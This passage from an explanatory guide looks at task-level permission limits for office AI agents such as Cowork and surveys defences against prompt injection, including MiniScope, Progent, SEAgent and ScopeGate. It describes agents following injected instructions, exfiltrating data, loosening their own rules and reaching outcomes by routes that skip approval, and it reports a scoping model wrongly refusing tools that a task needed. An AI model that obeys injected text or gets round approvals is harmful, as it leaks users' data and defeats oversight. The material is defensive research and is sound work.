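Nobody can install Cowork under the security-oriented posture, so companies that want to use it have to choose between the other two.

PromptArmor points out that one set of controls rarely suits a whole tenant, since groups such as executives' assistants, sales staff, and finance and legal teams need different ones. It recommends no more than a pilot for high-risk groups, such as executives, finance and legal, until a company has its main protections in place. In Priya's company, the marketing department might get Cowork with all plugins, while a few of the 40 people in finance try it without plugins that can change data elsewhere.

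The postures control who may use Cowork and what it can connect to, whereas RAC, RCD and download blocking apply to sites. Giving finance staff the balanced posture doesn't protect the finance site from a marketing employee's agent if marketing can still open the site. A company therefore has to choose restrictions for its sensitive sites as well as its staff. An administrator can, however, apply the DLP rule for external email to particular accounts, so the company could use it for finance, where a forged invoice might carry an injection, and let sales keep asking Copilot about customers' emails.

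## Can access be limited to the task at hand?

A task-level permission would change with each request an employee makes to an agent, whereas settings for a site or a group of staff stay the same. If Priya asks an agent to summarise a pricing folder of 200 files, the agent gets the right to read that folder and loses it when it finishes. Priya can still open all 40,000 of her files, but an attacker who hijacks the agent during the task can reach only those 200.

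The time limit does little against an injection in the current task, because the attack happens while the permission is still valid. It mainly stops permissions from piling up. An agent that kept access to Monday's pricing folder, then Tuesday's contracts folder, would soon have broad access again. *CreepScope* (2026) treats these as separate problems, since an agent can pass the check on every request and still hold rights it no longer needs.

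Ordinary permissions can't limit access to a single task. According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a permission such as files.read doesn't specify the task's purpose, the relevant documents or the permitted recipients, and it doesn't expire when the task ends. Something has to translate a request such as "summarise the pricing folder" into limits that software can check.

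### Do agents hold back by themselves?

That translation would be unnecessary if agents used only the access each task required. In *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested how agents use their authority when an attacker tries to misdirect them. They set up 122 tools for email, files, databases, cloud servers and other uses. A language model wrote 100 legitimate requests, which needed an average of 5.67 tools each, and 50 malicious ones, each with a plausible reason for the harmful action. The researchers combined each legitimate request with five randomly chosen malicious ones, which gave 500 attacks per model in each of two working modes.

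Agents that chose each step as they went carried out 90.55 per cent of the attacks, and agents that first wrote a complete plan carried out 79.05 per cent. With planning, GPT-5's rate fell from 90.2 to 71.2 per cent, but DeepSeek-V3's rose slightly. Zhang and colleagues tested no defences, and newer models may resist better, so these figures don't predict how often Cowork would follow an attacker's instructions. But they are a good reason not to rely on an agent to resist attacks on its own.

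### Three ways to set the limits

Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, calculate permissions from the agent's plan. Their software sits between the agent and services such as Outlook, Gmail and Slack, and keeps the user's credentials so that the agent never holds them. The agent submits a list of the calls it wants to make. MiniScope looks up which of each service's published permissions allow those calls, then finds the set that covers them all at the lowest total cost:

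minimise Σ cost(v) · x(v)

Here x(v) is 1 if MiniScope selects permission v and 0 if it doesn't, and cost(v) is the number of different calls that v allows. Suppose a plan needs two calls. One permission covers the first call and has a cost of 4, another covers the second and has a cost of 5, and a third covers both and has a cost of 7. MiniScope selects the third because the first two have a combined cost of 9.

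The user can then refuse the selected permissions or allow them once, for the session or always. In an example from the paper, a user asks the agent to reply to an email that contains a hidden instruction to delete it afterwards. The agent adds the deletion to its plan, so MiniScope prompts the user for permission to delete messages, and the user notices and refuses.

MiniScope can't set finer limits than the services offer. If a service's narrowest permission for a file is Files.Read.All, the agent can still reach all 40,000 of Priya's files. MiniScope also doesn't stop an attack that stays within the permissions the user has granted.

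*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) sets finer limits by checking what the agent does with each tool. A language model reads the user's request and drafts rules, for example that the agent may send Slack messages only to Alice. Ordinary software between the agent and its tools then blocks any call that no rule allows. After each result, the model can propose new rules, and another program checks whether they would allow anything the old ones didn't. Rules that only narrow the agent's access take effect automatically, but any expansion needs approval.

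On AgentDojo, a benchmark with simulated office, banking, travel and Slack tasks, Progent reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 39.9 to 1.0 per cent. On a second benchmark, the share fell from 70.3 to 3.9 per cent. The agents completed about as many legitimate tasks with Progent as without it.

*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes SEAgent, a system that applies fixed rules whatever the user asks for, an approach called mandatory access control. A language model labels each tool in advance, and people check the labels. The labels show, for instance, whether the tool changes anything, how sensitive its actions are and whether its results may contain text written by a stranger. SEAgent then tracks how information flows between tools during a task. One rule blocks sensitive changes after the agent has read unfiltered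 text from outside.

SEAgent cut the success rate of attacks on the AgentDojo benchmark from 39.14 per cent to zero. But Ji and colleagues measured its usefulness on different benchmarks, so they have no figure for how many AgentDojo tasks the agent could still complete. That matters because the rule could block a lot of office work. If Priya's company labelled incoming email as unfiltered and sending as sensitive, her agent could summarise a supplier's message but not reply to it.

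| | MiniScope | Progent | SEAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the policy? | Software derives it from published permissions, and the user approves it | A language model drafts it, and people can add fixed rules | People write fixed rules and check the tools' labels |
| How does the task affect it? | The agent's plan determines the permissions | The request and later results determine the rules | It doesn't |
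| Where is the check? | A gateway that holds the credentials | Between the agent and its tools | Between the agent and its tools |
| Successful attacks on AgentDojo | Not measured | 39.9% before, 1.0% after | 39.14% before, 0% after |
| Legitimate work | Not measured | About the same as before | 68–75% of tool calls correct, compared with 63–79% without SEAgent |
| Added delay | 1–6% | Probably more than MiniScope, because a language model updates the rules | Under 0.01 seconds for rule checks, but up to about 4 seconds for its memory system on short tasks |

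### When the task is vague

An agent often can't know at the start what a task will require. In an example from Shi and colleagues, a user asks an agent to do whatever an email from Alice says. The agent learns only after opening the email that it must read other messages and post a summary in Slack. Permissions that are too narrow would prevent it from finishing, but permissions that cover everything Alice might ask for would hardly limit an attacker.

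*Delegated Authorization for Agents Constrained to Semantic Task-to-Scope Matching* (El Helou, Troiani and colleagues, 2025) measures how well a language model can judge which tools a task needs. In the paper's design, a trusted program passes the user's original request to the server that issues access tokens. The server compares that request with the access the agent asks for, and issues a short-lived token for only the requested access that matches.

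The model, GPT-4o, judged 96 per cent of tool requests correctly when a task needed one tool, but only 72 per cent when it needed three. Most of the extra errors were refusals of tools that the agent needed. One refusal can stop a whole task, and when the researchers combined the decisions for each three-tool task, the rate of wrongful refusals reached 78 per cent. The model did better on a second dataset, where the requests listed each step more explicitly. A current model might make fewer mistakes, but it would still have to guess when the user hasn't said what is needed.

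A task may not even have a single narrowest set of permissions. Suppose an agent could find last month's invoices either in Priya's mailbox or on the finance site. Access to each exposes something that access to the other doesn't. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) notes that Zhu and colleagues don't discuss whether MiniScope's best answer is unique. By default, MiniScope chooses by counting calls, so it could choose a permission that exposes salaries over one that exposes several harmless lists.

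These problems are smallest when the user can select the material directly. If Priya selects the pricing folder on her screen, ordinary software can limit the agent to that folder without interpreting her request.

### Can an attacker mislead the model that sets the permissions?

If a language model sets an agent's permissions, malicious instructions in an email might cause it to loosen them. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warned in March that hostile text in a tool's results could lead Progent to relax its own rules. Progent's current version, from May 2026, addresses this by requiring approval for every expansion of permissions.

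That protection depends on how carefully the user reviews each expansion. In their main tests, Shi and colleagues approved every expansion automatically to imitate a careless user, so the low attack rate of 1.0 per cent depended partly on the rule-writing model resisting the injections. No attacks succeeded when a person reviewed the rules, but the researchers assumed a reviewer with strong security awareness.

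Another solution is to fix the limits before the agent reads anything an attacker could have written. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) does this for coding agents. Before the model can see the project's files or any tool results, it predicts what the task will need, and software makes that prediction the upper limit on the agent's access. The drawback is that the agent can't adapt to a task like Alice's, where the instructions are in the email.

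In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) argues that no part of the policy should come from a model's output, even if people prepare the policy in advance. This would rule out Progent's method of drafting rules. People would also have to write and maintain every rule, which is manageable for an agent that pays refunds but much harder for a general office assistant.

Mellafe Zuvic also distinguishes between which tools an agent has and what it may do with them. An agent with a tool for changing a payout account could enter an attacker's account number, which looks like any other. Mellafe Zuvic examined three popular toolkits for building agents, LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, and found that none checked such values against a policy by default.

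His alternative, ScopeGate, compares the values in each call with limits that people set outside the model's reach. It blocked all 48 prepared attempts to get round it and all 29 unauthorised calls from an AI attacker that learned from its refusals. It also allowed all 10 legitimate calls in one test. Ten is a small sample, though, and a system that wrongly blocked a quarter of legitimate calls would still have about a 6 per cent chance of allowing all ten.

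For Priya's agent, such a rule could allow email only to her manager. An injection could still put false information in the summary, but it couldn't send the summary to a stranger. But the rule has to cover the right values. A list of approved recipients would not have stopped the Cowork theft, because the message went to the employee's own account.

### Harmless permissions that combine

Reading a contract and sending an email are both ordinary office tasks, but an agent that can do both can leak the contract. In its July 2026 advice on agents, Microsoft describes an agent with access to email, files, support tickets and program code. Each connection may look low-risk by itself, but the agent can combine information and actions in ways nobody approved.

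*Bounded Agents* (2026) addresses this by adding forbidden combinations to the permissions. It defines an agent's scope as S = (R, A, D, X), where R is the resources it may use, A the types of action, D the classes of data and X the combinations of actions it may not perform. When one agent passes work to another, the second agent's scope is:

(R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)

When one agent passes work to another, the second agent may use only what both agents' scopes allow, and it must obey the prohibitions in both. If the first agent is forbidden to combine reading personnel files with sending external email, it can't get around this by passing the work on. According to *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), the system keeps a history of the session so that it can recognise forbidden combinations.

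The result depends on how finely the company defines the actions. If "send email" covers both internal and external messages, a rule against sending email after reading personnel files also stops Priya's agent from emailing her manager a summary of those files.

A company may also spread permissions over several agents that each look safe but are dangerous together. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) proposes checking for dangerous combinations before the agents start work. The company could then require approvals for those combinations or redesign the agents' permissions.

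### How many approvals will people read?

Most of these systems ask a person to decide the difficult cases. When Zhu and colleagues simulated three months of requests to an agent that used Gmail, MiniScope needed confirmation for 18 to 60 per cent of them, depending on how cautious the simulated user was. At those rates, an employee who made 500 requests would have to answer 90 to 300 prompts.

Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that people who see too many detailed prompts may approve everything without reading. MiniScope therefore groups similar calls under one permission. One simulated user saw a quarter as many prompts as they would have with a separate decision for each type of call, but each approval covered more. In Progent's tests, only 6 per cent of rule changes needed approval, because the rest narrowed the agent's access. That figure counts rule changes, not requests, so it isn't directly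 comparable with MiniScope's.

Approvals also help only if the agent can't get the same result another way. *AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) tested this in three coding agents: OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and the independent OpenCode. It listed 599 outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the project or reading a file of passwords, and worked out which were possible in 13 configurations of the agents and who had to take part in each.

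In Codex's normal modes, the assistant could achieve 53 per cent of the possible outcomes alone and needed a human or AI reviewer for the rest. In Full Access mode, it could achieve all of them alone. The number of possible outcomes barely changed, from 597 to 599, so the main effect of Full Access was to remove the reviewer.

OpenCode's planning mode restricts the agent's usual file-editing tool. But the agent could still edit files through the command line, and both of OpenCode's modes allowed the same 537 outcomes. Gemini CLI's planning mode removed the command line too, which cut the possible outcomes from 552 to 76.

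Chen and colleagues measured what the agents' settings allow, not how often agents misuse them. Coding agents have more routes to most outcomes than office agents do. But the Cowork theft also used a route that needed no approval, so administrators should look for such routes in office agents too.

### Microsoft's advice and its products

In the same July advice, Microsoft recommends giving each agent a permanent identity with minimal rights, and adding stronger rights only for as long as a job needs them. It suggests roles for small units of work, such as "Summarize labeled documents", and separate roles for reading and writing. It also advises giving agents a list of approved tools and requiring extra approval for deleting or exporting data. Microsoft warns that temporary access without an expiry date becomes permanent in practice.

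Giving an agent a role is less precise than giving it access to one folder. An agent with the role "Summarize labeled documents" might be able to read every labelled document in the company, even if Priya asked about only one. But a company can set up a few dozen roles in advance, whereas it can't write a new policy by hand for every request. Microsoft (2026) reported on 17 November that organisations had registered more than 50 million agents since May in Agent 365, its product for monitoring and managing agents.

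Microsoft's products support parts of this advice. On 3 December, Microsoft (2026) said that one use of its current Entra features is to reduce standing privileges, the rights an account holds all the time. Cowork's plugin controls, website limits and approval prompts also fit the advice, but none of them restricts Cowork to one folder for one task. Customers can't easily add a system like Progent, because Microsoft runs both Cowork and the tools Cowork uses for Microsoft 365.

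A company that builds its own agent can come closer. Its software could give the agent a Selected permission for the pricing folder when Priya chooses that folder, and remove the agent's role there when the task ends. This has two weaknesses:

- **The software that assigns the roles needs powerful rights of its own.** It should take the choice of folder from Priya's click and never from the agent, or an injected email could ask for a different folder.
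- **Download links can outlast the role.** A link that the agent obtained during the task may still work for a short time afterwards.

Other projects would build task limits into the permission system. In *PAuth*, a project on Microsoft's research site, Sharma, Jiang and colleagues propose that submitting a task should authorise only the operations it implies, such as transferring $100 to Bob, rather than transfers in general. *Beyond OAuth* (2026), which describes the same system, adds that no permission should remain afterwards. This works better for concrete tasks than for vague ones such as "deal with Alice's email".

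A draft internet standard, the IETF's *OAuth Mission* (2026), would tie short-lived tokens to an approved task. Its basic level doesn't check individual actions, so a token for emailing a summary to Priya's manager wouldn't by itself ensure that the email contained only the summary. A second level adds such checks, and the draft recommends it for agents that take consequential actions on their own.
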